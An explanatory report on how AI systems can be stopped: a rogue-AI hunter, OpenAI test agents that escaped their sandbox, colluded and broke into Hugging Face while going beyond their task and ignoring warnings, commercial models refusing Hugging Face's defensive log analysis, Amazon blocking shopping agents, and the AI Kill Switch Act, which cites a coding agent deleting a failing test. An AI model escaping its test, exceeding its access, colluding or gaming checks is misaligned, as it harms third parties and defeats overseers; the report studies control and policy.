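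Such software would have to break into new systems and adapt faster than the AI could remove it. Ideally it would have a kill switch, so that people could get rid of it after the crisis. Vermeer treats the switch as optional, because stopping the AI might matter more than recovering afterwards, and because the AI might discover the switch and use it. Leaving the switch out would be a serious risk. Welchia was far simpler, and most of its copies disappeared only because its author had given it an expiry date.

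The second version, "hunter/killer AI", would look for copies of the rogue AI and remove them. This is closer to what police did with PlugX, but PlugX did not resist removal. The hunter would have to break into systems that the rogue AI had taken over and defeat it even as it changed its methods, while remaining under human control.

Vermeer suspects that the last two requirements may be incompatible. If the hunter has to wait for a person to approve each step, the rogue AI can move in the meantime. If the hunter can act without approval, people have released a second AI that spreads by itself and breaks into computers. That AI could become a new problem even if it defeated the rogue one.

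The hunter might have a large advantage in computing power, however. A rogue AI would have to gather its computing power from machines it had broken into, while governments could give the hunter whole data centres. Vermeer thinks this might make up for the restrictions needed to keep the hunter under control, provided that more computing power makes such a system more capable. The advantage would shrink if the rogue AI had already taken over data centres.

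The hunter would also need to recognise its target. The FBI could identify each web shell by its location on the server, but a rogue AI might be a copy of a model that thousands of businesses run legitimately. A hunter that searched for the model would disable those businesses' copies too, and one that searched for suspicious behaviour would miss rogue copies that showed none. It could also be hard to know who is behind an attack. RAND's *Infinite Potential*, an exercise in which participants advised the US president during a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents, identified attribution as a key need for shaping the international response.

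A hunter released by one country would enter computers in many others, whose governments might reasonably take it for an attack. Vermeer therefore recommends that countries plan together before any crisis, which could allow faster, more local responses. Vermeer also concludes that preventing such an AI from spreading matters most, because none of the three options is likely to stop it reliably once it has spread.

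## Hugging Face stops another company's agents

Hugging Face runs a website where people share AI models and the datasets used to train and test them. In July 2026, AI agents broke into its internal systems. The company cut off their access and announced the attack before it knew whose agents they were. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, did not realise until a week after the cut-off that the agents were its own.

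OpenAI had been testing how well its models could attack computers, using a set of exercises called ExploitGym. It had switched off some of the models' safeguards for the test and meant to isolate the agents from the internet and from each other. But about 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages, and some 700 of them joined the attack, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, studied the agents' transcripts at OpenAI's offices. They concluded that the agents were mainly looking for clues about how OpenAI scored the exercises.

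### Two and a half days inside

Most of these dates come from OpenAI's technical report of August 2026:

| Date in July 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Wednesday 8 | Agents under test at OpenAI reach the public internet |
| Saturday 11 | Agents enter Hugging Face's systems |
| Monday 13 | Hugging Face cuts off their access |
| Thursday 16 | Hugging Face announces the attack, with the owner still unknown |
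| Friday 17 | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the attack affected its data |
| Sunday 19 | An alert leads OpenAI to investigate its agents' activity inside its own systems |
| Monday 20 | The two companies compare evidence and connect the agents to the attack |
| Tuesday 21 | OpenAI announces that the agents were its own |

The agents got into Hugging Face's systems early on Saturday. The last action that Hugging Face recorded came at 14:14 UTC on Monday, after its security team had cut network access, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026). The intrusion therefore lasted about two and a half days. Accounts that give four and a half days count from 9 July, when the agents were still working from other companies' machines.

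Several of Hugging Face's security tools raised alerts during the attack. According to noze, nobody rated the alerts as severe enough, and they were not connected soon enough to show that a single attack was under way. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits AI software with eventually connecting them. Knight Capital similarly had 97 unread warning emails, and nothing about them prompted anyone to act.

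The weekend probably made the delay worse. Hugging Face's announced fixes included an alert system that contacts a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the old system did not do so reliably. The agents went from running commands on one machine to having administrator access across several groups of machines in less than 13 hours. A responder who started on Saturday afternoon, rather than Monday morning, could have prevented much of that.

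### What software did and what people did

Hugging Face's detection software uses a language model to separate real problems from daily noise in security alerts. The software flagged the attack, and people then ended it. The security team cut the network access, and staff closed the routes the agents had used, cancelled stolen credentials and rebuilt the affected machines. They also brought in outside forensic specialists and reported the attack to the police.

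Hugging Face reconstructed the attack mostly with AI analysis agents, which it ran over a log of more than 17,000 actions. These agents worked out the order of events, listed the credentials that the attackers had touched and separated real damage from decoys. The company estimates that this took hours instead of days.

OpenAI (2026) credited Hugging Face's "security team and agents" with detecting and stopping the activity, so software may also have helped stop it. But Hugging Face describes using AI to detect and analyze the attack, and does not claim that a program decided by itself to end it.

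A program with that power could have acted within minutes on Saturday. The main objection to automatic retaliation, that it may hit an innocent stranger's computer, is much weaker when a company disconnects its own machines. A mistaken disconnection would have interrupted a service for Hugging Face's users until an engineer restored it. Whether that risk is worth taking depends on how often the alerts are wrong, and the company needed triage software because so many of them are.

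### Stopping agents without knowing whose they are

When Hugging Face announced the attack, it did not know which model the attacker had used. It thought the model might be a commercial one with its safeguards bypassed, or an open one with no restrictions. This made no difference to the cut-off, because a stolen password should be disabled whoever holds it, and a company needs nobody's permission to do that on its own systems.

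Revoking a key also disables copies that the defender has never found. In September, Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face* described more than 80,000 pieces of attack code that the agents had left on a public link-shortening service. Some contained Hugging Face keys, and anyone could have read them for over two months. Hugging Face had not known about that list of links, but the keys no longer worked because it had revoked them in July.

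It was hard to know which credentials to revoke because the agents had disguised the data they took. A simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets, and Hugging Face found the rest after its AI tools helped decode the traffic. It also began replacing other credentials as a precaution and advised its users to replace theirs, which meant extra work for many people the attack had not affected.

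The agents lost access to Hugging Face's systems but could keep running at OpenAI, since Hugging Face did not disable them. A summary of Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), reproduced in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), also mentions a "counter-intervention" in which the company retrieved the agents' logs from an outside machine that the agents had taken over. The summary does not explain how the company did this or whether the machine's user agreed. Copying logs is much milder than disabling a machine, but if Hugging Face copied them without permission, it came close to the hacking back that American law forbids.

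The cut-off also does not explain all of the fall in activity. Recorded actions fell from 7,677 on Saturday to 3,892 on Sunday, before Hugging Face intervened. METR found that many of the agents' runs had ended together around the start of Sunday, including those of every central coordinator it had identified, but could not establish why. Its transcripts support Hugging Face's account that the agents lost access on Monday. METR and OpenAI had agreed to leave the extent of the security breach out of the investigation, but METR had no stake in making Hugging Face's defences look good.

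### Commercial models that refused to help

Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, which run on their providers' computers. The logs were full of real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards blocked many of its requests. Forlini (2026) identified the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*.

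Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai that anyone can download and run on their own machines. No provider could block the work, and the stolen credentials in the logs never left Hugging Face.

For Hugging Face, the refusals amounted to a false stop. It was relying on tools that somebody else controlled, and they refused its requests because those requests looked like an attacker's. Meanwhile, OpenAI had deliberately reduced the safeguards on the attacking agents. The refusals affected the analysis, so they probably did not delay the cut-off itself. But the analysis showed which credentials to cancel, and without a substitute model Hugging Face might have left stolen keys working for longer.

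A provider cannot solve this by helping everyone who claims to be investigating an attack, because attackers would make the same claim. Diana Kelley, head of security at Noma Security, argued in SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways* (2026) that no leading provider offered genuine investigators a verified way past the safeguards. OpenAI did have a trusted-access programme for security work, but it admitted Hugging Face only after the attack. Such a programme helps most if defenders can join before an attack.

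Hugging Face did not blame the safeguards as such. It advised other companies to prepare for an attack by choosing and testing a capable model that they can run themselves. That is sensible for a company with its own computing equipment and AI engineers. A small firm would find this advice harder to follow, and would benefit more from being able to prove its identity to a provider.

### Would a right to disable the agents have helped?

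Even if the law had allowed Hugging Face to disable the agents wherever they were running, this would have been little use on the weekend of the attack. The activity reached Hugging Face through public web services, exposed user accounts and an outside customer's machine. Hugging Face would have had to trace the agents back to OpenAI and then break into a research system it knew nothing about.

Perez reaches a similar conclusion from a much larger set of cases. Two language models coded some 1,400 incidents of AI harm, and Perez kept 1,213 for analysis. In roughly 80 per cent of those, nobody stopped the system. Where a stop was possible but absent, the missing element was mostly technical means in cases involving agentic systems and legal authority in cases of economic or informational harm.

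However, stopping the activity at its source could have protected others, because Hugging Face's cut-off left it free to continue elsewhere. On 19 July, six days after the cut-off, agents gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's own research systems. Some of them used a different model from those used in the original attack.

OpenAI was in a much better position to stop the agents, but it still needed time. It halted the active ExploitGym tests on 20 July and reported three days later that it had shut down everything running on the model family mainly responsible. On 29 July it found and shut down one more version. An outsider with a legal right to disable the agents, but no knowledge of how OpenAI's systems were laid out, would probably not have done better.

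OpenAI had also missed an earlier chance to stop the agents. On 27 June, a monitoring tool alerted its staff to unusual network activity, which they traced to an ExploitGym test. The staff on call advised that stopping the run was unnecessary. The agents' activity later overwhelmed an internal server, which OpenAI took offline on 5 July. OpenAI fixed some of the weaknesses and resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. The agents reached the internet again the next day.

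*OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) describes this as one of several warning signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some early signals could have prompted a faster response. The people on call in June could not have foreseen an attack on another company, but they already knew that agents were using an internal server in ways nobody had intended. Only OpenAI could have paused the test to find out why, and doing so would have been worth the lost research time.

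This suggests that a power to order the owner to stop would be more useful than a victim's right to strike back. The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in Congress the same month, addresses shutdown powers. But an order to stop requires knowing who the owner is, and until 20 July nobody knew it was OpenAI.

### Whom Hugging Face could have called

Hugging Face called the police. It could also alert companies whose services the agents were using. The most useful call would have been to OpenAI, and Hugging Face's evidence included a clue pointing there, the network name of an OpenAI server.

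An investigator who recognised the name could reasonably have phoned OpenAI to ask, but would not have had enough evidence to justify disabling the server. The name did not prove who was responsible, because attackers can plant a false trail and OpenAI might have been another victim. The agents were in fact attacking OpenAI's systems too.

It is less certain that OpenAI would have acted on the call. In June, its staff had traced similar activity to the same test, so they could probably have found the source, but they had also decided to let the test run. A report that the agents were inside another company's systems should have changed that decision, but the call would have had to reach someone with the authority to stop the test on a Saturday.

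OpenAI and Hugging Face talked on 17 July, when OpenAI asked about its own data, but neither realised that OpenAI's agents were involved. Three days later, OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, describes how OpenAI then learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled them because of the attack. This showed that the companies were investigating the same event.

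Appealing to the agents would probably have failed. According to Swarm traces, they ignored clear warnings from Hugging Face that the data they were taking was sensitive. METR found transcripts in which agents recognised in their reasoning that the attack was outside their assigned task, but joined in anyway.

### What the hosting company could have done

The agents operated partly from a machine hosted by Modal, a company that rents out computing power. Modal's technology chief, Akshat Bubna, told Reuters that a Modal customer had published a service that let anyone on the internet run code there (quoted in Willison, 2026). The agents used the service without breaking into Modal's own platform.

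Modal could have shut down that one service without knowing who owned the agents. The agents began running commands there on 9 July, two days before they entered Hugging Face, so an early shutdown might have disrupted the attack before then. But Modal would first have had to notice the activity, and a customer's machine running code for strangers may look normal on a platform built for running code.

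A shutdown would also have interrupted the customer's legitimate work, and it might not have stopped the agents for long, because they had other ways to send and receive data. Modal would have needed to disconnect the machine and preserve its contents rather than delete it, because Hugging Face reconstructed the attack largely from logs that the agents had left there.

Perez proposes an emergency power to order infrastructure companies to make such stops. That would help if a host knew about an attack and refused to act, but in this case Modal first needed a warning.

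### If Hugging Face had guessed wrong

The easiest mistake would have been to blame whoever seemed to be sending the commands. That could have meant disabling the Modal customer's machine and everything else running on it, or accusing the Hugging Face users whose passwords the agents had found online. The customer had left a service open and the users had leaked their passwords, but none of them had attacked anyone, and neither lapse would have justified destroying their work.

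Schneier argues that the same attack by a Chinese company's model would have been an international crisis. If Hugging Face or the American government had wrongly blamed a Chinese company's model, an out-of-control test in the United States could have caused a confrontation with China.

Disabling every OpenAI system would have been too broad a response, even with the right company identified. About 700 of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched in these tests took part in the attack. A full shutdown would also have cut off businesses and members of the public who were using the company's ordinary products.

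Hugging Face could risk being wrong within its own network, because if it had cancelled an innocent user's key, the user could have requested a new one.

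## Amazon shuts out a customer's shopping agent

Unlike the agents that broke into Hugging Face, a shopping agent has a customer's permission to use the customer's own account. In 2025 Amazon told the AI company Perplexity to keep its agent out of Amazon's store, and the two companies have been in court since.

Perplexity makes a web browser called Comet, which runs on the user's computer and includes an optional agent, the Assistant. A user who has logged in to Amazon can tell the Assistant to find a pack of batteries for under $12 and order it. The Assistant sends screenshots of the page to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on how to navigate the site. The orders still come from the customer's computer, so Amazon can easily mistake the agent for the customer.

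Both the customer and Amazon have reasonable claims. The customer is spending their own money and wants to choose which agent helps them shop. Amazon owns the store's computers, and its customers have accepted conditions of use that require agents to identify themselves.

### How the dispute reached the appeals court

The companies had clashed over an earlier product. Amazon's lawyer, Kaba (2025), writes in *Demand to Cease and Desist* that in November 2024 Perplexity was placing customers' orders through a few Amazon accounts it managed. Perplexity agreed to stop and to keep its agents out of the store until the companies agreed on terms. It then released Comet without such an agreement.

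| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 August 2025 | Amazon blocks the Assistant from customer accounts; within a day, an updated Comet gets past the block |
| 31 October 2025 | Amazon demands that Perplexity stop disguising its agent |
| 4 November 2025 | Amazon sues |
| 9 March 2026 | A district court bars Perplexity's agents from customer accounts |
| Mid-March 2026 | The Ninth Circuit appeals court puts the ban on hold |
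| 4 August 2026 | The appeals court lifts the ban |
| 10 September 2026 | The appeals court rejects a further request from Amazon |
| 21 September 2026 | Amazon files an amended complaint |

The account of the August block comes from Amazon's complaint, which PPC Land quotes. Amazon says Perplexity designed the update to evade the block. Perplexity disputes that it knowingly changed how the agent identified itself.

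The ban was a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while a case continues. It also required Perplexity to destroy the Amazon data its agents had obtained, according to eWeek's *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access*. The appeals court suspended the injunction before it took effect, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

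Amazon then asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider the August ruling, but the court left it in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). In its amended complaint, Amazon accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court (Constantin, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026). The amended complaint appears to be the latest step as of December 2026. The Assistant is allowed to keep shopping on Amazon for now, but the lawsuit continues.

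### Amazon's case for keeping the agent out

Amazon's first premise is that it controls its own servers. In its complaint, quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Amazon sues Perplexity for alleged violations of Computer Fraud & Abuse Act* (2025), Amazon compares Perplexity to an intruder who uses code instead of a lockpick. But the comparison leaves out the customer, who has a right to use the account and let the agent in. At the appeal hearing, Judge Eric Tung suggested that the user might be "giving the key to Perplexity", as Stockopedia reported. The customer may be breaking Amazon's terms by letting the agent in, but that doesn't make Perplexity an intruder.

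The second premise is that agents should identify themselves. A browser identifies itself to each website with a line of text called a user-agent string. Amazon wants that line to show when an agent is in control, and accuses Perplexity of passing Comet off as Google Chrome. In a public statement, Amazon compared shopping agents to food delivery apps and online travel agencies, which it said operate openly and respect a business's decision not to take part.

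Requiring shopping agents to identify themselves would help Amazon trace a faulty agent and contact its developer. But Amazon could also use the identification to block the agent, which gives the developer a reason not to identify it. The requirement would be fairer if agents that identified themselves had a real chance of being admitted.

Amazon's third premise is that Comet puts customers' data at risk. Its lawyer cited reports that Comet was vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides text that the agent mistakes for its user's instructions. The lawyer also objected that Perplexity's terms let it collect passwords and payment details. Perplexity replies that it has dealt with the reported risks and that Amazon's own expert could not fully reproduce them. The appeals court found Amazon's evidence weak. Only one of the expert's examples involved a shopping site, and it wasn't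 Amazon.

Comet's privacy is still in dispute. On 30 November 2026, *Perplexity hit with class action lawsuit over Comet browser's privacy lapse* (Chen, 2026) reported a suit over whether the browser's setting for access to browsing history works. The allegation doesn't show that Comet endangers Amazon accounts. Customers can decide to risk their own data, but Amazon has to deal with fraud across many accounts, so it has some reason to be more cautious than any one customer.

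Amazon also argues that the agent shops badly, because it may miss the best price and doesn't offer to add a product to a delivery the customer is already expecting. SiliconANGLE (2025) noted early reviews from customers who didn't always get what they wanted. But a disappointed customer can stop using the Assistant. The appeals court found this harm to Amazon rather abstract, and thought it unclear how much customers would hold the Assistant responsible when they had chosen to use it.

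Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which also bars victims of hacking from hacking the attacker in return. A company can sue under the Act only if it has lost at least $5,000 in a year. The district court counted the hours that Amazon's staff had spent building tools to block Comet toward this threshold. This reasoning is partly circular, because a company could reach the threshold through what it spends on blocking the agent. The appeals court did not rule on the point.

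### Perplexity's case for letting it in

Perplexity argues that an agent has the permissions of the person it serves, according to Digital Watch's *Perplexity’s Comet hits Amazon’s policy wall*. By that reasoning, a customer who may order batteries may also use software to order them. Perplexity compares the Assistant to Apple's Safari browser, which can fill in a shopper's address and card details at checkout.

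One objection is that customers can't pass on a permission they don't have, and Amazon's account conditions don't allow undisclosed agents. Perplexity could answer that breaking those conditions is a matter between Amazon and the customer. That answer would protect Perplexity more than it would protect the customer, whose account Amazon might suspend.

The comparison with Safari is also weak, because Safari doesn't choose which batteries to buy. The Assistant navigates the store on instructions from Perplexity's servers, so Amazon argues that the Assistant's actions are Perplexity's. Perplexity replies that the software has no intent apart from the user's instructions. According to the complaint, a Perplexity executive told Amazon that Comet was not "agentic", which contradicted the company's marketing.

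Inherited permission also doesn't account for scale. A friend who shops for one household can get only that household's orders wrong, but a fault in Perplexity's servers could misdirect orders in every account its agent is using. Each customer may have agreed to use the agent, but none can judge that wider risk.

### What the appeals court decided

The district court held that the agent needed Amazon's permission as well as the customer's, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). The appeals court lifted the ban without deciding whether that was right.

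The Act punishes someone who intentionally "accesses" a computer without authorisation. Writing for the appeals court in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, Judge Smith (2026) concluded that the customer accessed Amazon's computers, using the Assistant as a tool. Perplexity probably hadn't accessed them, so it didn't matter whether Amazon had authorised it to. The court relied on the digital rights group EFF and others, who explained that Perplexity's servers never connect directly to Amazon's.

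Four earlier cases shaped the argument:

- *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016) is the closest to Amazon's case. The Ninth Circuit held a company liable for sending messages through Facebook, with users' permission, after Facebook had told it to stop. The district court relied on this decision, but the appeals court noted that it had only assumed that the company "accessed" Facebook's computers.
- In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled for a police officer who had misused a database that the officer was entitled to search. The Ninth Circuit took its definition of access, the act of entering a computer system or part of one, from this case.
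- In *hiQ v. LinkedIn* (2022), the Ninth Circuit upheld an order that stopped LinkedIn from blocking a company that collected public profiles. The court cited it to show that the Act is aimed at hacking, but Amazon's customer accounts, unlike those profiles, are behind passwords.
- In *Meta v. BrandTotal* (2022), a district court found no liability under the Act for a browser extension that passed on data Facebook had already sent to its users. The Ninth Circuit considered this an imperfect match, because the Assistant appears to do more than collect data.

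The Act is mainly a criminal law, so courts resolve ambiguities in favour of the defendant. The judges also worried that Amazon's reading could make its own customers criminals for helping Perplexity get in. The Knight Institute's *Amazon v. Perplexity AI* (2026) describes a brief, filed with the American Civil Liberties Union, warning that the same reading would discourage journalists and researchers who use automated tools.

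In *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, McCarthy (2026) repeats an earlier description of the district court's decision as "a shockingly poor effort". That seems harsh, since *Power Ventures* also involved a company that had its users' permission and ignored the platform's refusal.

The appeals court's ruling is narrow. It left open whether Perplexity might be found to "access" Amazon's computers if new evidence showed that Perplexity had more control over the Assistant. Amazon's amended complaint may be meant to supply that evidence, because Amazon now says evidence from Perplexity's own servers contradicts what Perplexity told the court. The judges also said Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service.

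### Telling a security reason from a commercial one

Amazon earns money by showing ads to shoppers, and fewer people see those ads when agents shop for them. It also has its own assistant, Alexa for Shopping, which replaced an earlier assistant, Rufus, in May 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Puts Alexa Inside the Shopping Search Bar in AI Push* (2026). Perplexity told the appeals court that Amazon was trying to stifle competition and "bombard" users with ads (Atkins (2026), in *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told*).

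Amazon may be worried about security and also want to protect its advertising. Blocking Comet would serve both aims, so the block is weak evidence of Amazon's motive. How Amazon decides which agents to admit would be better evidence.

Published criteria for admitting agents would help most. Amazon has published terms for agents, but it also wants developers to accept its decision on whether an agent may enter. In its letter to Perplexity, Amazon sets no security standard that would get Comet admitted. Such a standard might require an agent to resist a known set of prompt injection attacks and ask the customer to confirm each payment. If Comet met the standard and Amazon still refused to admit it, security would no longer explain the refusal.

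Another test is whether Amazon holds its own agents to the same standard. It could run the same attacks against Alexa for Shopping and publish both sets of results. Amazon also has an experimental agent, "Buy for Me", that buys from other retailers inside Amazon's app, according to PYMNTS's *Amazon Tightens Platform Access as AI Shopping Agents Expand*. By Amazon's own rule, that agent should identify itself to those retailers and leave when they ask. Amazon could reasonably demand more evidence from outsiders, since it can inspect its own agent's code but not Comet's.

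Amazon gave Perplexity ample notice, objecting before Comet's release and several times before suing. It offered no independent appeal, but the lawsuit had a similar effect because judges examined the security evidence. A company that blocks an agent by technical means avoids that scrutiny unless the agent's developer sues.

### Blocks and traps without a court order

On 20 September 2026, ten days after its latest defeat in court, Amazon began blocking Muse, an AI agent made by Meta. Amazon had first asked Meta to remove the store from Muse, but Meta declined, according to *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (Bishop, 2026). Shoppers who used Muse began to see a message saying that an unauthorised agent was violating Amazon's conditions.

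Amazon's reasons were again mixed. It said Muse didn't identify itself and appeared to store customers' login details, although Meta had said Muse could not see passwords. Amazon also complained that agents bypass the personalised parts of its pages, which is at least partly a commercial objection.

Kitson (2026) reported in *Amazon blocks shoppers who use Meta’s latest AI agent* that the block kept customers out of the store while they were using Muse. Most would lose only the few minutes it takes to shop for themselves, but a customer who relies on an agent because of a disability could lose much more. TechSpot reported in *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) that Amazon planned to block Google's and OpenAI's agents too. That would leave Amazon's own assistant with far less competition in the store.

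Amazon had used a milder measure against OpenAI in November 2025. It changed its robots.txt, a public file that tells automated visitors which pages to avoid, to exclude the agent that fetches live information for ChatGPT users. eMarketer's *Amazon moves to shut out ChatGPT bots as agentic shopping pressure rises* notes that the file isn't legally binding, so it excludes only agents whose developers choose to respect it.

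The discussion site Reddit set a trap instead. Its *Complaint* (2025) accuses Perplexity and three other companies of getting around the protections on its content. Reddit had planted a test post that only Google's search engine could read, and says the text appeared in Perplexity's answers within hours. The trap didn't inconvenience ordinary users, who couldn't see the post, and it gave Reddit evidence to present in court. It would have been little use against Comet's shopping agent, which enters an account the customer has already opened.

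## Laws that would let governments order an AI system stopped

Amazon can block a shopping agent only from its own store, but a government can order the company behind an AI system to stop it for everyone. An American order had that effect in June 2026, although it mentioned only foreigners. Members of Congress later proposed laws specifically to allow such orders, but none had passed by December.

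### An order about foreigners that cut off everyone

Anthropic released a new AI model in two versions that month. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to selected organisations that defend computer networks or run infrastructure. Claude Fable 5, which the public could use from 9 June, had filters that passed questions about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model.

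On 12 June the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both versions for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not identify its users' nationalities, so it withdrew both versions for everyone. According to Perez, the government cited a way to bypass the safeguards but disclosed no specific national-security finding. Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and already known, that other public models had comparable abilities, and that nobody had shown any harm.

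Anthropic could not have reliably identified foreign nationals by location, because a German student in Boston is a foreign national and an American working in Berlin is not. Internet addresses and payment cards don't reliably show nationality either. The company also had only 90 minutes to devise a check, according to an Axios headline that Perez cites. The order was narrow on paper, but how many users it affected in practice depended on how precisely Anthropic could separate them, which an official who wants a narrow stop needs to find out first.

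Anthropic then trained a filter that blocked the demonstrated method. The company began restoring Fable on 30 June and had it running worldwide on 1 July. American users had lost access for about two and a half weeks, even though the order never mentioned them. Whether this was a false stop depends on how much the method would have helped someone dangerous, and the government published nothing that would settle that.

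The government did not publish the order or state its legal basis. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein's argument that the United States has enormous power over advanced AI but no coherent legal framework for when to use it. An executive order signed a week earlier had not provided one. It stated that it did not authorise mandatory approval of new models, and it did not specify who could halt a model already in use. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe systems, but said it should do so through a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

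OpenAI delayed its GPT 5.6 model the same month, complying under protest with a government request. The request was based on voluntary agreements, not an order.

### Which companies the AI Kill Switch Act would cover

The most detailed American proposal is the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill before Congress. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July, two days after OpenAI announced that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. The press release from Lieu's office, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), presents the bill as a response to that attack and to the June episode, in which the Commerce Department had to "awkwardly use an export law".

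The bill would cover a company that runs a powerful AI system, or a product that contains one, and offers that technology to others through an online service or similar connection. The company and its affiliates must also together have taken in at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year. A system counts as powerful if the computing used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at current cloud prices. The Secretary of Homeland Security would have to update these definitions within 90 days and every year after.

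The revenue condition would exempt a start-up with a dangerous model and few customers. The condition about online services would exempt a company that only publishes its model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) for others to download. Such a company couldn't recall the copies anyway. For example, Hugging Face analysed the July attack with a downloaded model, and that model's developer couldn't have switched off Hugging Face's copy even if ordered to.

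A covered company would have to maintain the ability to do four things:

1. Stop inference, the process by which the model produces its output.
2. End users' access to the system.
3. Suspend a particular account, user or pattern of use that the company or the Secretary identifies as a risk.
4. Shut the system down.

Suspending particular users is the most useful of these, because the company could cut off one criminal while a hospital kept using the same model. It would not have let Fable's American users keep their access, though, because Anthropic would still have needed to know every user's nationality.

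The Secretary would write the detailed rules and would have to consider gentler measures, such as slowing a system down, switching off one of its capabilities, or moving the work that depends on it to a backup or an earlier version. The Secretary would also have to weigh the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure. This is the closest the bill comes to requiring a safe state, but it only requires the Secretary to consider the risk. The timetable is also odd, because the rules requiring companies to be able to shut systems down are due within 90 days, while the government's voluntary standards for how to do it are not due for 180.

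### What would justify an order

The Secretary could issue an emergency order only after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. Any of these would count:

- Sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down, or interference with one.
- Conduct that the developer or operator did not intend and that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage.
- Concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
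- A "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

A system that had killed nine people and done $99 million of damage would not reach the bill's threshold for deaths and damage, but loss of control requires no harm. The bill's examples of loss of control are serious, such as a system that gains unauthorised access to its own weights, but the definition is wider. Read literally, it could cover a coding agent that is told to repair a program and instead deletes the test the program was failing. The main protection against a shutdown over something so small is a requirement that the Secretary's order be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident.

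None of these events counts if it happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Developers deliberately provoke bad behaviour in tests, so some exclusion makes sense. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking a structured test when they escaped from it. The government could argue that the attack was outside the test once the agents had reached another company's computers, but OpenAI could argue that the test was still running.

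The emergency power fits the June episode even less well. People had found a way past Fable's safeguards, but nobody had publicly shown that the model had hidden anything, resisted a shutdown or pursued a goal of its own. The power might therefore not have applied to either incident the sponsors say the bill addresses.

Supporters have described a broader power than the bill contains. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the government could act when a system "poses a credible risk of catastrophic harm". In the bill, a credible risk is relevant to the milder measures that companies might have to be able to take, but an order requires an incident that has already happened. That should prevent some false stops, but it could also cause a missed stop if officials had good evidence that a system was about to do something terrible. The difference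 between the two powers is smaller than it looks, because most of the incidents listed in the bill can happen before the system hurts anyone.

### From the order to the appeal

The Secretary would act through the director of the cybersecurity agency CISA, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The order would go to the company, as California's geofencing messages go to the firms that run driverless cars. Nothing in the bill lets one AI system stop another. A company under attack from somebody else's agents would have no formal role either, though it could report the attack in the hope that the Secretary would act.

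A company that received an order would have to preserve the model's weights and its telemetry, the automatic record of what the system was doing. Keeping the weights would let investigators study the system and let the company restart it if the order turned out to be a mistake. The company would also have to tell users, as far as practicable, how the order affected them, and confirm to the Secretary that it had complied. Officials would then verify compliance through an audit, inspection or other forensic review. The Secretary would have to report to Congress on each order, but the bill sets no deadline for the report.

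The company would have 48 hours after receiving an order to petition the Secretary to reconsider. The petition would not suspend the order. The Secretary would then have five days to decide, and failure to respond would count as a refusal. The company could also ask the federal appeals court in Washington to review the order if it filed within 60 days. Only the company would have these rights, so a hospital whose software stopped working along with the model would have to rely on the company to make its case.

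The bill sets no expiry date for an order and no conditions for lifting one. The grounding of the 737 MAX was also open-ended, but airlines knew which corrections would end it, whereas a company under this bill might not know what it had to fix. Automatic expiry, which suits California's emergency zones, would be risky for a model that had resisted being shut down. Requiring the Secretary to renew the order at intervals, with fresh reasons each time, would protect the company without letting the system restart by default.

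A company that broke the emergency provisions could be fined up to $20 million a day, after notice and a chance to be heard. Other violations carry fines of up to $2 million a day. For a company that barely meets the revenue condition, at about $1.4 million a day, the larger maximum means each day's fine equals about two weeks' revenue. A company with revenue of $36.5 billion a year, or $100 million a day, could cover a day's fine with about five hours' revenue and might find disobedience cheaper than a shutdown. The provision that lets the Attorney General seek a court order matters more for a company that size, because ignoring a judge has worse consequences than a fine.

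### What has happened in Congress

According to the U.S. Congress record, the bill, H.R. 9917, was introduced in the House on 23 July. It does not appear to have come to a vote since. If it has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

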